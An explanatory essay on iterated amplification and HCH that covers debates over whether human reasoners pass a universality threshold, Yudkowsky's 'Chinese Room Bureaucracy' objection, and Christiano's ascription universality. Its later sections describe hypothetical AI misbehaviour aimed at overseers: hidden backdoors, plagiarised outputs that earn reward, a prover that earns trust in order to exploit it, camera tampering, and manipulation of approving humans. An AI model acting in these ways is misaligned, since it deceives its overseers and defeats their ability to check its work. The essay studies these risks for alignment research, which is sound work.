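Feedback on translations is harder to use. Suppose large groups of copies judge how likely each of two readings of a sentence is, the system chooses the wrong one, and a customer returns the translation. When a neural network makes a mistake, its training method calculates how much each weight contributed and adjusts them all. A programmer checking translation software would look for intermediate results that seemed wrong, but that takes the feel for language that the tree has lost. Someone suggested starting from the right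 answer and asking at each node how the answers it received should have been different. This would take about as long as the original work, and Dai objected that the node itself might have made the mistake.

Using outside experts also brings back the risk of corruption that small inputs were supposed to remove. Dai argued that a system learning from an expert in large chunks may corrupt the expert and then learn the corrupted version, while a system learning in small chunks can't get all the information it needs. He also asked what advantage amplification would have over learning the skill directly by machine learning if the early copies could only carry out literal-minded tasks.

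Christiano accepts the narrower aim of matching systems trained by reinforcement learning, which improve by trial and error. He thinks copying human expertise raises different problems, not all of which have clean answers. A critic asked whether narrowing the aim was cheating, because competitors could copy experts freely. Christiano thought that a potentially harmful source of information is a problem with or without AI, and that people have to deal with each source separately.

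The reply also assumes that someone else has the skill or that the right data exist, which is true for French but may not be for a science nobody has developed yet.

### Which limits a more able human moves

Some limits come from missing information, such as the random function, the vocabulary of French or a particular user's values. Better reasoning helps little with these. A more knowledgeable H has more of the facts, but a reference book can supply the same facts more easily, since H's tools count as part of H. Reading faster helps when the information takes longer than a day to absorb. Otherwise the tree needs better access to it.

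A more capable H helps most with concepts that are too large for one copy to learn in its allotted time. A quick learner can grasp a bigger idea in a day, and a physicist already knows many of the ideas. But greater ability only moves the limit, since there can always be another theory that takes longer than a day to learn. The limit would disappear if copies above some threshold of ability could divide any concept among themselves.

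Tacit skill is different because a more able H may lose more of their ability when the task is split up. When copies see only fragments, a brilliant translator and a competent one could perform equally badly, while someone who can explain how sentences work could do better than both. Raising H's ability therefore helps if H can put the skill into words, if small questions can draw it out, or if at least one copy can see the whole task. Developers choosing a base human for such a tree should test candidates on fragments, since someone's performance on whole tasks may be a poor guide to how well copies of them would work together.

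## Whether ordinary humans are above a threshold of universal reasoning

If copies of a person could always find some way to divide a difficult idea among themselves, the alchemists and textbook writers would only have needed more time. Christiano holds a similar view. According to Zhu's FAQ on his agenda, he thinks that chimps are not universal reasoners but that most humans past some level of intelligence are. Enough copies of a person above this threshold, given enough time, could reach any conclusion that a cleverer person could, while adding copies of a person below it would at some point stop helping. In *Towards formalizing universality*, Christiano asks whether "large enough teams of humans can carry out arbitrarily complicated reasoning", or whether some kinds of reasoning work even though humans can never understand them.

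### Following a program and finding one

Zhu defines a universal reasoner as one that can implement any Turing machine by thinking for long enough. A Turing machine is an idealised computer that reads and writes one symbol at a time according to a fixed table of rules, and every computer program has an equivalent Turing machine. Nearly everyone qualifies under this definition. A patient twelve-year-old with the table, a pencil and unlimited paper can run any program, and so can a tree with a shared memory. If a strong chess program needs a billion elementary steps per move, a person doing one step a second would take about 32 years per move and would play as well as the program without knowing why the moves were good.

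A person who runs a chess program by hand didn't write the program and can't vouch for it. This hardly matters in chess, but amplification is supposed to work out things that nobody has programmed yet, by steps that people would approve of. Running an unknown AI by hand is no safer than running it on a computer. So the claim that ordinary humans are above the threshold has to mean something stronger: that copies of a person who start without the program can find the ideas they need and judge whether those ideas are sound.

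The physicist David Deutsch holds that people can in principle understand anything that is understandable. *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, an online discussion of this view, includes two objections. The first is that running a computation isn't the same as understanding it. Someone with an infinite notebook and infinite time could probably compute the Ackermann function at (5, 5), a number far larger than the function's 19,729-digit value at (4, 2), but understanding also involves forming opinions about a thing and fitting it into a picture of the world. The second is that there is a limit to the concepts a finite mind can entertain, so no finite creature ever becomes universal.

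Defenders of universality usually argue that people can make up for a small working memory with pen and paper. This works for long multiplication, where only a few digits matter at a time. Paper helps less with an idea whose parts all affect one another, and nobody has shown that every useful idea can be worked through a few parts at a time.

### Why there might be a threshold at all

A toy model shows how ability could have a sharp threshold. Suppose every question has a difficulty score, and a copy of a person can answer anything up to 20 unaided and split any harder question into two subquestions that are each one point easier. A question of difficulty 100 then takes 80 levels of splitting and about 10²⁴ copies at the bottom. A cleverer person who can answer questions up to 30 unaided, and whose subquestions are two points easier, needs 35 levels and about 34 billion copies. Both can answer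 the question, but someone whose subquestions are as hard as the original never can, however many copies are available.

On this view, the threshold separates people who make at least a little progress when they split a problem into subproblems from people who make none. Two people above the threshold may need vastly different amounts of computation, but they can eventually solve the same problems.

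But the model assumes that splitting keeps working at every difficulty, and it might not. Suppose a person's splits gain a point on any question up to 150 and nothing on harder ones. That person has a ceiling at 150, and a cleverer person might have one at 200. There would then be a series of ceilings and no universal threshold. The threshold claim is in effect that people in the relevant range have no such ceiling.

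Hubinger (2020) similarly writes in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* that amplification should be good enough at the jobs people want advanced AI for, as long as a human can always break a task that is too hard into easier ones. It would fall short if those jobs need flashes of intuition that a tree of people can't replicate. Hubinger adds that the condition only has to hold for the sort of person who supplies the training data, not for an arbitrary, untrained human.

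Zhu argues that all difficult and creative insights come from chains of smaller and easier ones, so copies can split up even the search for an approach. This describes some discoveries well, but Zhu assumes, without giving evidence, that it describes all of them. A mathematician's insight may draw on thousands of problems seen over decades and arrive without any intermediate steps that the mathematician could pass to someone else.

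One evolutionary argument puts the threshold close to the human level. If it were far lower, some earlier species would have crossed it and started accumulating knowledge before humans did. Humans were the first, so they probably crossed it recently and not by much. This supports Christiano's view of chimps, but it is less reassuring about humans, because a species that only just crossed the threshold may well have members on both sides of it. The humans who accumulated that knowledge also had whole lifetimes, teachers and very different colleagues. Their success is evidence about societies, and it may not apply to a tree made up of one person's days.

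Christiano's public statements from 2018 are more tentative than the view Zhu attributes to him. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, *Paul Christiano on how OpenAI is developing real solutions*, he discussed the threshold in connection with debate, a related scheme in which two AIs argue for rival answers and a human picks the winner. He thought it very likely that debate and amplification either both work or both fail. With a weak enough judge, he said, the honest debater has no particular advantage. The hope is that once the judge is capable enough, longer debates lead to more accurate conclusions. He raised the questions of whether such a threshold exists and whether humans are above it, but didn't claim to know the answer to either.

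Christiano's account of how a good judge might improve is close to the toy model. In easy cases, the judge's snap guess is right more often than chance. A short debate that ends in a snap guess does better than the guess alone, and a long debate that ends in a short debate does better still. If the snap guess is unrelated to the truth, the debates cannot build on it.

Christiano also described a test case that worried him. A smart person with a lot of practice at judging, but no calculus, has to decide between two quantum physicists who disagree about an experiment at a particle accelerator. The judge has no chance of building a reasonable model of quantum mechanics during the debate. Christiano could imagine this working but found it "an incredibly intimidating prospect". He noted that society has a poor record of settling disputes across very large gaps in expertise, although experts often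 do convince people who know slightly less than they do.

Brain size may not determine whether a reasoner is above the threshold. Christiano pointed out in the same interview that a brain far smaller than an insect's is enough to beat people at chess, because human brains are so badly suited to it. Human brains are better suited to science than to chess, but nobody knows how much better. He found it conceivable that a mind about as smart as a crow, if designed for science, would beat humans at science quite badly. If so, a single scale with chimps below the threshold and people above it is too simple, and the threshold depends on whether a mind can apply its thinking to open-ended problems at all.

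### Fermat's last theorem at IQ 120

Zhu's most concrete argument for the threshold concerns a person with an IQ of 120 who knows no mathematics beyond arithmetic. Could this person, given unlimited time, prove Fermat's last theorem? The theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2, and it took mathematicians more than 350 years to prove. Zhu expects most readers to say no, and builds the opposite answer from four premises. A person with an IQ of 180 could do it in 2,000 years. A person with an IQ of 160 could make as much intellectual progress in 100 years as the first person makes in one. The same exchange rate holds between 140 and 160, and between 120 and 140. The person with an IQ of 120 therefore needs

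2,000 × 100 × 100 × 100 = 2 billion years.

The factor of 100 is a guess, so the table shows how much the result depends on it, assuming the same factor, k, at each of the three steps. The last column converts the years into a tree in which each copy thinks for one day and can ask the next level ten questions. This conversion generously assumes that a day of a copy's time is as useful as a day in one long life.

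| Factor per step (k) | Years needed at IQ 120 | Levels in the tree |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 million | 10 |
| 100 | 2 billion | 13 |
| 1,000 | 2 trillion | 16 |
| 10,000 | 2 quadrillion | 19 |

Multiplying k by ten makes the person a thousand times slower but adds only three levels to the tree. In the idealised scheme, each round of amplification is perfect and adds one level, so the slower person needs three extra rounds. Nobody could run such a tree directly, and real training would lose something each round, but the table shows why Christiano's supporters don't worry much about slowness, since extra levels can make up for any finite slowdown.

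The premise about the person with an IQ of 180 rests on the observation that people with IQs under 180 made most of the progress in mathematics. That progress took many people. If ten thousand mathematicians each spent thirty years on work that the proof draws on, the theorem took 300,000 years of thought, which is 150 times Zhu's figure. That raises the total for IQ 120 to 300 billion years and adds two levels to the tree. A more serious problem is that one of those mathematicians might see in an afternoon what another would never have thought of, and a single person thinking for 2,000 years would lack that variety.

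The premises about the lower steps must hold for every year of the cleverer person's work, including the hardest one. They look generous for ordinary learning, since a student with an IQ of 120 needs far less than a century to learn what a student with an IQ of 140 learns in a year. But by Zhu's figures, the person with an IQ of 140 needs 20 million years for the proof. If any of those years produces an idea that someone with an IQ of 120 could never have or replace, no amount of time would let the slower person do that year's work, so the total time is infinite. The argument would then fail, though its conclusion could still be true, because the slower person might find a different proof that avoids the idea.

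IQ also ranks people against one another rather than measuring a quantity. About one person in 11 scores above 120, one in 260 above 140 and one in 30,000 above 160. The ranking doesn't imply that each 20-point gap makes the same difference to how long people take.

Zhu could make each premise easier to accept by taking smaller steps. If making up for 20 points takes 100 times as long, making up for one point takes about 1.26 times as long, and it is hard to deny that someone one point lower can keep up by taking 26% longer. But steps that small are just as hard to deny at 119, at 90 and at 60, and the argument gives no reason to stop at any particular point. If a similar chain ran all the way down to chimps, it would prove that chimps can do number theory, which Christiano doesn't believe. So by his own account, there is a step somewhere that no finite amount of extra time can make up for.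 The argument gives no reason to think that this step lies below 120, so it illustrates the threshold claim much better than it supports it.

Proving Fermat's last theorem is also too easy a test. Anyone who can check mechanically whether each line of a formal proof follows from earlier lines can find a proof by trying every string of symbols in order of length. If the shortest formal proof has a million symbols drawn from an alphabet of 100, there are about 10^2,000,000 strings of that length to try. The search is wildly impractical but finite, so even someone with very limited reasoning ability could finish it given enough time, and the example can't separate people with a ceiling from people without one. The threshold matters for questions whose answers nobody can check mechanically, such as whether a scientific explanation is good or whether a plan is safe, because a copy who comes across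 the right answer still has to recognise it.

### Many short lives and one long one

Zhu's argument is about a person with an IQ of 120 who thinks for 2 billion years without a break, but no copy in HCH thinks for more than a day. Applying the argument to amplification therefore also requires assuming that a tree of short-lived copies can do anything one long-lived person could.

Christiano originally described HCH as a stand-in for a person's enlightened judgment, which encourages this reading. A later online discussion illustrated the equivalence with a business owner who can't write a good contract. After a year of studying the relevant law, the owner would write one as well as an expert. Real businesses can't wait that long, but perhaps a team of 2¹⁰⁰ copies of the owner could do equally well without the year of study. A critic saw no reason at all to expect HCH to have the same benefits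 as a human thinking for a long time, and asked where the idea had come from.

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher whose post had started the discussion, replied with the example of buying a house. There are hundreds of possible cities, each with dozens of neighbourhoods, each with dozens of features such as safety, price and things to do. A person with plenty of time would check them one by one. With an army of clones, the person could instead assign one clone to each feature of each neighbourhood, have others combine those reports into a judgment of each neighbourhood, and run a knockout tournament between neighbourhoods. With 200 cities, 30 neighbourhoods in each and 20 features per neighbourhood, that takes 120,000 small judgments and a tournament of 13 rounds.

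The critic answered that this assumes problems factor, meaning that they split into separate pieces, and Cotra agreed. House-hunting factors well, while a contract is harder. If the contract has 40 clauses, the copies can check each one, and can check all 780 pairs for conflicts. But someone also has to know that a court may read clause 4 differently because of something missing from clause 19, which is the kind of thing the year of study teaches.

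The critic described HCH as an infinite bureaucracy, in which the total thinking time may be vast but nobody thinks for long. HCH's defenders largely accepted this. One said that HCH doesn't have to be literally equivalent to a human thinking for a long time, and that the safety argument only requires a large team of non-experts to be as capable as an expert. Christiano said that if all goes well, one can think of the tree as a human thinking for a long time, but that nobody knows yet whether all will go well. He also doubted that "a human thinking 10,000 years" has a clear meaning. People tend to assume that such a person would stay well-intentioned, but he noted that this isn't guaranteed for a tree or for a person who really lived that long.

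A tree can imitate a long life by passing notes along. A copy works for a day, writes down its progress, and asks a fresh copy to continue. Suppose each copy has eight hours and reads 250 words a minute, so it can read 120,000 words in its day. If each copy adds 500 words that every later copy needs, then after 240 days reading the notes takes the whole day and progress stops. Summaries and pointers let a copy working on clause 4 skip the notes on the rest, but they help only as far as the work can be divided, so the critic's point still applies.

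The long-lived person has the same problem on a different scale. No brain can hold 2 billion years of memories, so that person would also spend most of their time reading notes they had forgotten writing. But they could spend a decade mastering a subject before adding to it, while a copy has only part of a day to master what it needs. The two are nearly the same for ideas that can be learned in a day, but with larger ideas the tree has the same difficulty as in the relativity textbook example.

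### Yudkowsky's bureaucracy

Yudkowsky's objection starts from an answer Christiano gave when Yudkowsky pressed him on what an amplified system would look like before training compresses it. Christiano described people who live for a single day and pass one another's phone numbers around, none of whom has any concept of the whole picture. Yudkowsky called this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy", and by his account Christiano found the name amusing and perhaps not inappropriate.

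The name refers to a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows a rulebook for manipulating Chinese symbols, and his answers convince people outside that someone in the room speaks Chinese. Searle concluded that running a program isn't enough for understanding. Yudkowsky instead concludes that the room as a whole can understand Chinese while the man inside doesn't. But then the man has no influence over what the room says. If the room orders dinner, the order won't reflect his taste in food, because he doesn't know he is ordering it.

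In the same way, Yudkowsky argues, a person's good intentions apply only to what that person understands. If a large group of well-meaning people understands something that none of its members does, the members' good intentions don't apply to it. Letting members depart from the rules when they see fit doesn't help, because they can't tell whether the thing they don't understand serves good or bad ends.

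He asked how a system of such people could invent Hessian-free optimisation, a method of training neural networks. The people are smart, know only arithmetic at the start, can get as far as understanding algebra by the evening, and then vanish. A neural network learns by adjusting its weights, which may be millions of numbers, to reduce its error. The simplest method measures the slope of the error and takes a step downhill. A better step also allows for how the slope itself changes. With one weight, this is a single number, much like acceleration. With a million weights, it is a table of a trillion numbers, called the Hessian, which is too big to store. Hessian-free optimisation never writes the table down. It needs only the product of the table with a chosen direction d, and it can estimate that by measuring the slope twice, at the current weights w and a tiny distance ε along d:

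table × d ≈ [slope(w + εd) − slope(w)] / ε

Someone who has learned algebra that day can do the subtraction and the division, but Yudkowsky asks how anyone in the system would think of doing them. He chose the example because acceleration is a good metaphor for a second derivative, but he knows of no metaphor that would explain this method well enough for someone to use it in an engineering design. Even if one existed, he doubts that someone without calculus would invent it. He ruled out in advance the solution of having the copies operate a Turing machine that runs a powerful AI, because they would be no more in charge than an immortal dog trained to do the same job.

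Yudkowsky understood that the realistic version of the scheme would start with agents less bright than the average person. He wasn't sure that people with an IQ of 90 who live for one day would ever invent fire or the wheel. If the group did produce something much smarter, perhaps by searching for whatever its members approve of most, he expected the result to manipulate them into approving, because such people are not secure systems.

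Christiano replied that he doesn't assume that aligned parts make an aligned whole. He thinks a system becomes misaligned because of specific pressures in it that optimise for the wrong thing. His plan is to build weak agents without such pressures, combine them in a way that adds ability without introducing the pressures, and repeat. He agreed that well-meaning agents can still set up a harmful optimisation between them, as the copies managing the savings did, and that the scheme then faces its original problem again. He said the remaining disagreement was about whether cognitive work can be decomposed.

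This reply makes safety depend on the same skill as capability. A group that can't reach a new method by steps its members understand can still find one by blind search, which is the kind of pressure Christiano wants to keep out. So if the base human is below the threshold, the tree may still become more capable, but only by dangerous means. In Yudkowsky's example, the person with an IQ of 90 can still be useful but can't supervise what the copies end up running.

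Yudkowsky and Christiano agree on more than the tone of their exchange suggests. Yudkowsky compared amplification to taking a network that plays Go a little better when it runs for longer, training a second network to match in one pass what the first reaches after 100, then running the second for longer, and so on. AlphaGo can check its progress against the rules, which determine who won. The network in Yudkowsky's example has only its own evaluation of the position, so the process stops at whatever evaluation the original network would eventually settle on. He concluded that amplification works only if the thing amplified could become very smart in the limit by itself. Christiano accepted that amplification does no better than letting the human think for arbitrarily long. He didn't consider this a strong objection, because he expects humans, even those with only a short time each, to converge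 on good enough answers.

Yudkowsky thinks a civilisation of long-lived copies of Christiano could do good things. His doubts are about copies that have both short lives and modest ability. The copies are limited to one day because developers can't collect enough training examples if each takes a month. Ten thousand examples take about 27 years of people's time at a day each, and more than 800 years at a month each. Longer lives would answer part of his objection, but they would make the training data more expensive to collect.

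Christiano thinks experiments could settle the question. He suggested finding simple, concrete tasks on which he and Yudkowsky had different intuitions, and testing them. First he wanted Yudkowsky to say more precisely what he expected to fail, since inventing new algorithms was far beyond the machine learning of 2018. Yudkowsky asked what true, narrower assumption the scheme depends on, given that "aligned parts make an aligned whole" is false, and how the understanding is supposed to arise. If Christiano had only a strong intuition that it would, Yudkowsky didn't know how to continue the discussion. Success on a small task might not satisfy him, because one person can still understand all of a small task. A modern language model that invents an algorithm wouldn't settle the question either, because the model was trained on the work of millions of people who had more than a day to learn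 and think.

### What the complexity results leave out

Hubinger's proofs about HCH may seem to avoid this dispute. If weak HCH can solve every problem in EXP, and HCH with pointers can solve everything a computer can, then there seems to be no limit on what a tree of people can solve.

A standard construction shows where this power comes from. A Turing machine's run of 2³⁰ steps (about a billion) can be laid out as a grid with a row for each step and a column for each memory cell. A cell's contents at each step depend only on that cell and its two neighbours at the previous step. So a copy who is asked "What is in cell 512 at step 1,000,000?" asks three other copies about cells 511, 512 and 513 at step 999,999, then looks up the result in the program's table of rules. The copies at step 0 read the original input. Every question is short, because a step number takes at most 31 binary digits,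 and each copy does at most one lookup. The tree is about a billion levels deep, which the idealised definition permits.

Each of these copies is in the position of the twelve-year-old with the pencil. The construction shows that they can carry out a program someone has supplied, but it does not show whether they could have thought of the program or could tell what it would do.

Hubinger's assumption that the human can solve any polynomial-time problem is very generous, because the number of steps may grow as any fixed power of the input's length. If that power is 100, an input of length ten allows 10¹⁰⁰ steps, so this "human" is in many ways far more able than any person. A proof of this kind can also assume a human who already knows the right table of rules for the problem, whereas developers have to start with a particular person, who may have no idea which rules to use.

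Complexity classes also ignore constant factors, so an algorithm that takes a million times longer than another on every input belongs to the same class. By Zhu's figures, a factor of a million is the whole difference between IQ 180 and IQ 120. If the threshold claim is true, then, complexity classes don't capture what a smarter human adds. If it is false, the difference lies in which ideas a person can find and recognise, and the proofs already assume that the idealised human has any idea that can be written as a fast enough program. Either way, the results would be the same for someone with an IQ of 90 as for Christiano.

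### What a smarter human would add

If the threshold claim is true, a smarter base human reduces the computation the tree needs. By Zhu's figures, going from an IQ of 120 to 140 reduces it by a factor of 100, equivalent to removing two levels from a tree in which each copy asks ten questions. That saving is worth the effort of recruiting someone from the top 1 in 260 instead of the top 1 in 11, so even a firm believer in the threshold has reason to look for the smartest suitable person. More computing power could still make up for a slower person. Developers who had to settle for one would lose time and money, and perhaps their lead over a competitor, but they could eventually reach the same conclusions.

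If the claim is false, a smarter human changes which conclusions the tree can reach, and developers can't make up the difference by adding copies. The limit would vary from person to person, and even the smartest person alive would have one, so no choice among existing people could keep the scheme competitive indefinitely.

The threshold may depend on the subject, so that a person is above it for questions about contracts but below it for quantum mechanics. It may also depend on the time limit, so that someone who gets nowhere in day-long sessions could work out anything in month-long ones. In that case, developers could make up for a lack of talent with longer sessions, but they would get fewer training examples, as Yudkowsky pointed out.

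An experiment could distinguish the two main possibilities by building trees from copies or stand-ins of two people of different ability, then adding copies and measuring how hard a problem each tree can solve. If both people are above a threshold, the weaker person's tree should lag behind but keep improving, and should eventually match any given result of the stronger person's tree. If each person has a ceiling, the weaker person's tree will stop improving while the other continues to improve. In a small experiment, a long lag could look like a ceiling, because by Zhu's figures closing a gap of 20 points takes a hundred times as much work.

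## Whether the tree knows everything the overseen system knows

A tree that could solve any problem, given enough copies, might still be a poor overseer, because in each round it has to judge the work of another system that may have used information the tree lacks. Suppose developers train a model to write original stories, and it copies one from an obscure book. The overseer may be a far better writer and critic than the model, but it will reward the copied story unless it looks in that book. A model that designs computers could likewise hide a backdoor for an attacker. To catch such tricks reliably, the tree needs at least as much information as the model has.

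*Towards formalizing universality* tries to define this property, which Christiano calls ascription universality. He chose the awkward name partly to leave better names free for better definitions. He thinks the safety of iterated amplification depends largely on whether HCH has this property.

### What a computation believes

The overseer is a question-answering system A, such as HCH. One can find out what A believes by asking it. If A says that there are probably infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by two, then it believes this. This method would fail with a liar, or with someone who speaks only Spanish and is asked in English, but it only has to work for A.

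The overseen system can be any computation C, including one that doesn't answer questions, so its beliefs have to be inferred from its behaviour. If a program outputs 1 for the number 113,327 and would have output 0 had the number not been prime, one can say that it knows the number is prime. Someone watching a chess program might assume that it is trying to win and infer from its moves that it values a pawn at three turns. They could also assume that it is trying to look like a human player, and its moves would then reveal beliefs about what people do. Different methods therefore give different beliefs. Christiano doesn't pick one method but requires A to do at least as well as the beliefs that any reasonable method ascribes to C.

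A method of attributing beliefs is reasonable if it doesn't do the hard work itself. A program that prints "yes" in reply to everything gives the right answer about Fermat's last theorem, but if a method credits the program with knowing the theorem, the knowledge comes from the method. Christiano admits that this is the most informal part of his definition. When a reader asked whether a program that adds two numbers has beliefs about the rules of addition, he replied that it doesn't matter. He added that one could even credit it with beliefs about what pleases God, because arbitrary beliefs are no harder to beat. C is hard to match only when it has done real work to make its beliefs accurate.

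### When one set of beliefs dominates another

One party can be better informed than another without being more accurate on every question, because learning a true fact can make some estimates worse. Suppose a die under a cup shows 4. Someone who knows nothing about the roll gives each number a one in six chance. Someone who has learned that the number is even gives 2, 4 and 6 a one in three chance each. The second person is better informed, but their estimate of the chance that the die shows 6 is further from the truth.

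Christiano therefore defines the comparison from the point of view of a judge, who has beliefs too. Write 𝔼[X] for the judge's estimate of a quantity X, and 𝔼¹[X] and 𝔼²[X] for the estimates of the two parties. For a yes-or-no question, X is 1 if the answer is yes and 0 if it is no, so the estimate is a probability. Then 𝔼¹ dominates 𝔼² if, for every bounded quantity X and every suitable piece of information Φ about the two parties' beliefs,

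𝔼[X | Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)] = 𝔼[𝔼¹[X] | Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)]

Whatever the judge learns about what the two parties believe, the judge's best estimate of X equals the judge's best guess at the first party's estimate of X.

Suppose X is the number of faulty welds in a bridge, and the judge learns that the first party's estimate is 10 and the second party's is 40. If the first party dominates, the judge's estimate is 10. If the judge would estimate 15 instead, the judge thinks the second party may have noticed something the first missed, so the first party does not dominate. Information counts as suitable if it is simple to define and depends on only a finite number of the parties' estimates. This condition helps avoid paradoxes when X is about what the parties believe.

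Dominance depends on how each party reached its beliefs. Two programs might give the same estimate, one after a long calculation and the other by printing a number somebody guessed, and the judge might trust only the first.

The definition makes A dominant in the judge's opinion, which isn't a guarantee. Christiano thinks this is enough. If C has a plan to trick A, a judge who believes that A dominates C doesn't expect the plan to succeed, because A should know about any backdoor that would work. C can still get lucky, for example by relying on an assumption that A considers silly but that turns out to be true. A search through a million computations for one that fools A will probably find one. In that case, Christiano would require A to dominate the whole search, including the step that selects the computation.

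No fixed A can dominate every computation, since some computations will always be more sophisticated. Christiano therefore lets the overseer vary with the computation C and writes A[C] for the overseer that C requires. The family A[·] is ascription universal if, for every C, A[C]'s stated beliefs dominate the beliefs that any reasonable method ascribes to C. He hopes A[C] will need to be only slightly more powerful than C. For an idealised form of HCH with perfect optimisation, this would mean that, for some constant k, a tree with a budget of kn operations dominates any such tree with a budget of n. In practical versions, A[C] can also use C as a hint, so copies of the human could inspect a neural network's inner workings and the data it learned from. Christiano didn't think any of the practical versions he listed would plausibly be universal without additional mechanisms.

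### Earning the same beliefs as a program found by search

Christiano's test case resembles machine learning. C starts with a set of labelled images, searches through simple programs until it finds one that labels them well, and runs that program on a new image. If the program answers "dog", one might say C believes the image contains a curve typical of pictures of dogs. The judge has reason to trust that belief because the program has a good record, even if nobody knows why it works. So A can't dismiss the program's methods just because they are obscure.

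What HCH must do depends on the kind of program the search finds. The easiest kind reasons from explicit rules, such as that Bob's eyes are more likely to twitch when he is lying. Suppose the rule correctly identifies Bob's lies and truths nine times out of ten if it is sound, and half the time if it isn't. If it was correct in 27 of 30 past cases, that record is about 62,000 times more likely if the rule is sound than if it isn't. A copy that initially gave the rule a one-in-a-thousand chance of being sound should now give it about 98%. The copies can then follow the program's deductions and reach the same conclusions about new cases.

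A program that predicts what will happen in a room by simulating every atom is harder for the tree to match. If Alice is in the room, the simulation may determine whether she is angry, but it represents her anger only as an arrangement of atoms. The copies need a translation from atoms to people, which Christiano calls a bridging hypothesis. They would search for a translation that explains facts they already know about people, then use it to work out new ones. Christiano hopes this search won't be much harder than the one that found the simulation, because the simulation already had to fit many facts about people.

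Christiano's most difficult example is a program that forecasts the stock market by filling in a large table. Each row and each column stands for a claim, and the entry in row i and column j stands for the probability that claims i and j are both true. The entries must obey various rules. For instance, if claim 3 is certainly true, the entry for claims 3 and 5 must equal the probability of claim 5 alone. Of all the tables that obey the rules, the program chooses the one with the largest determinant (a single number computed from all the entries) and reads its forecast from one corner.

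If the forecasts keep coming true, the judge has reason to think the rest of the table is accurate too, so the tree has to work out what each unlabeled row means. There is a mathematical argument for why such a table should tend to be accurate, but Christiano doesn't expect the copies to be able to use it. Finding the argument could be much harder than finding the program, and an understandable version could be much longer than the program. He hopes the copies will instead find an interpretation of the rows that explains both why the program obeys those rules and why its forecasts are good. He calls this discussion speculative.

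The base human's ability matters here because the copies can test an interpretation only if one of them thinks of it. A statistician would probably recognise a table of joint probabilities quickly, while someone who had never seen one would have to discover the idea first. If both people are above the threshold of universal reasoning, the second may only need to search longer. The definition allows this if the longer search multiplies the work by no more than a constant factor, but the tree has to do the extra work every time the developers oversee a model.

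### Intuitions that nobody can explain

*Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?* questions whether the extra work would be a constant factor, or whether the tree could do it at all. Srinivasa Ramanujan was an Indian mathematician famous for sudden insights. He once heard a puzzle about a street with houses numbered from 1 to n, where n is between 50 and 500. The solver has to find a house where the numbers to its left and the numbers to its right have the same sum. A tree of patient copies could try all 451 values of n and find house 204 on a street of 288. Ramanujan gave a continued fraction, a formula made of nested fractions, that solves the puzzle for streets of any length. When asked how he did it, he said he knew at once that the answer was a continued fraction and then asked himself which one.

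According to the post, step-by-step reasoning can check such results, since mathematicians have verified most of Ramanujan's claims, but there is no reason to think it could reproduce the intuitions behind them. A tree might need to reproduce those intuitions to match an automated theorem prover that worked like Ramanujan. A reader thought the tree could take the prover apart, learn why it worked and then reason the same way, but doubted that this would keep the tree's computation within a constant factor k of the prover's. For example, if the prover uses a million operations and k = 10, the tree gets ten million. If the work of understanding a program grows with the square of its size, the tree needs a trillion.

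Another reader suggested that the tree could label any computation it can't understand within its budget as problematic. That is cautious, but it could rule out the systems that developers most want to use.

The tree may not need to share the intuitions. If a prover's claims keep turning out to be correct, the copies can rely on its next claim for that reason alone. This is harder when the prover also has information about things that nobody can check. A prover that tells the truth to win trust, and plans to exploit that trust later, has the same perfect record as an honest one, so the tree can't learn about the plan from the record, even though it needs to know about it.

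Christiano later said that he didn't find it very plausible that amplification could solve this problem on its own. A model that predicts what Alice will say may contain a good picture of what she is thinking. Developers can check the model's predictions but not its reports of her thoughts, so training might teach it to give whatever report sounds most believable. He expected that amplification would eventually miss some knowledge of this kind, and he classed the gap as an obstruction. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, describe a similar problem with a model that predicts what cameras will show. A planner that searches for actions whose results look good may choose to tamper with the cameras, and the model "knows" about the tampering even though the pictures look fine.

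Understanding the finished model may not be enough either. In *Nuances with ascription universality* (2019), Hubinger imagines replacing a deceptive system with a table that lists its output for every input. The table behaves just as badly but does no reasoning, so examining how it works won't reveal a deceptive belief. Distillation could have a similar effect if it copied the harmful answers without the reasoning that produced them. The reply in the comments was that A should dominate the whole training process, which is much harder than dominating the table. Researchers who could read everything inside a finished network would then still have to examine how training produced it. A later post, *Universality and the “Filter”* (2021), refines universality to explain a way of analysing the risks of a system's outputs.

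### Whose knowledge counts

The formula also makes universality depend on what the judge knows. Suppose the judge knows that a supplier went bankrupt this morning, and let X be 1 if that is true. The judge's estimate of X is 1 whatever Φ is, so universality requires the judge's guess at A's estimate to be 1 too. Since A's estimate can't be more than 1, the judge must be certain that A is certain of the bankruptcy. The same is true of everything else the judge knows.

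Christiano's example is a debate. If he decides the winner, the debate may be universal from his point of view. If Alice decides, it can't be universal from his point of view unless he believes Alice knows everything he knows. The same goes for an HCH made of copies of Alice. Developers can put many of the missing facts in her handbook, but a handbook can't easily supply know-how that takes years to acquire. A more knowledgeable base human can therefore make the tree universal for more people, but no base human can make it universal for everyone. If two experts each know something the other has no way to find out, neither expert's tree is universal for the other, however intelligent they are.

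One reader pointed out that the condition fails if the judge has just thought of a random number. The reader proposed a weaker condition: once the judge has heard A's estimate of X, learning anything else about the two parties' beliefs should not change the judge's estimate. This doesn't work either. Suppose two sealed envelopes contain the numbers 10 and 50, and X is the number in one of them. A knows both numbers but not which envelope counts, so its estimate is 30. The judge knows only that the first envelope counts. If the judge then learns that A believes the first envelope contains 10, the judge's estimate changes from 30 to 10. A therefore fails the new test just because it doesn't know which envelope counts.

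Christiano finds this dependence tolerable for ordinary products. Google's engineers might conclude that their AI serves its users reasonably well, and a user with different beliefs might disagree, as happens with other products. He is more concerned about schemes that protect the base human by limiting what each copy may read. People use some of their knowledge only on long inputs, like a translator's feel for a whole sentence. By the standard of someone who still has that knowledge, a tree of restricted copies fails by definition, even if it could do every task anyone cares about.

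Christiano suggests evaluating such a tree from the perspective of an equally impoverished judge, one who has lost the same knowledge. The developers would show that this judge trusts the tree, then argue that the judge's opinion is good enough for them to feel safe. Christiano fears that the second step begs the question, because someone has to decide whether the impoverished judge knows enough. A fully informed judge by definition can't consider the tree universal, and the impoverished judge would be vouching for itself. He thinks the approach is "probably OK" but subtle.

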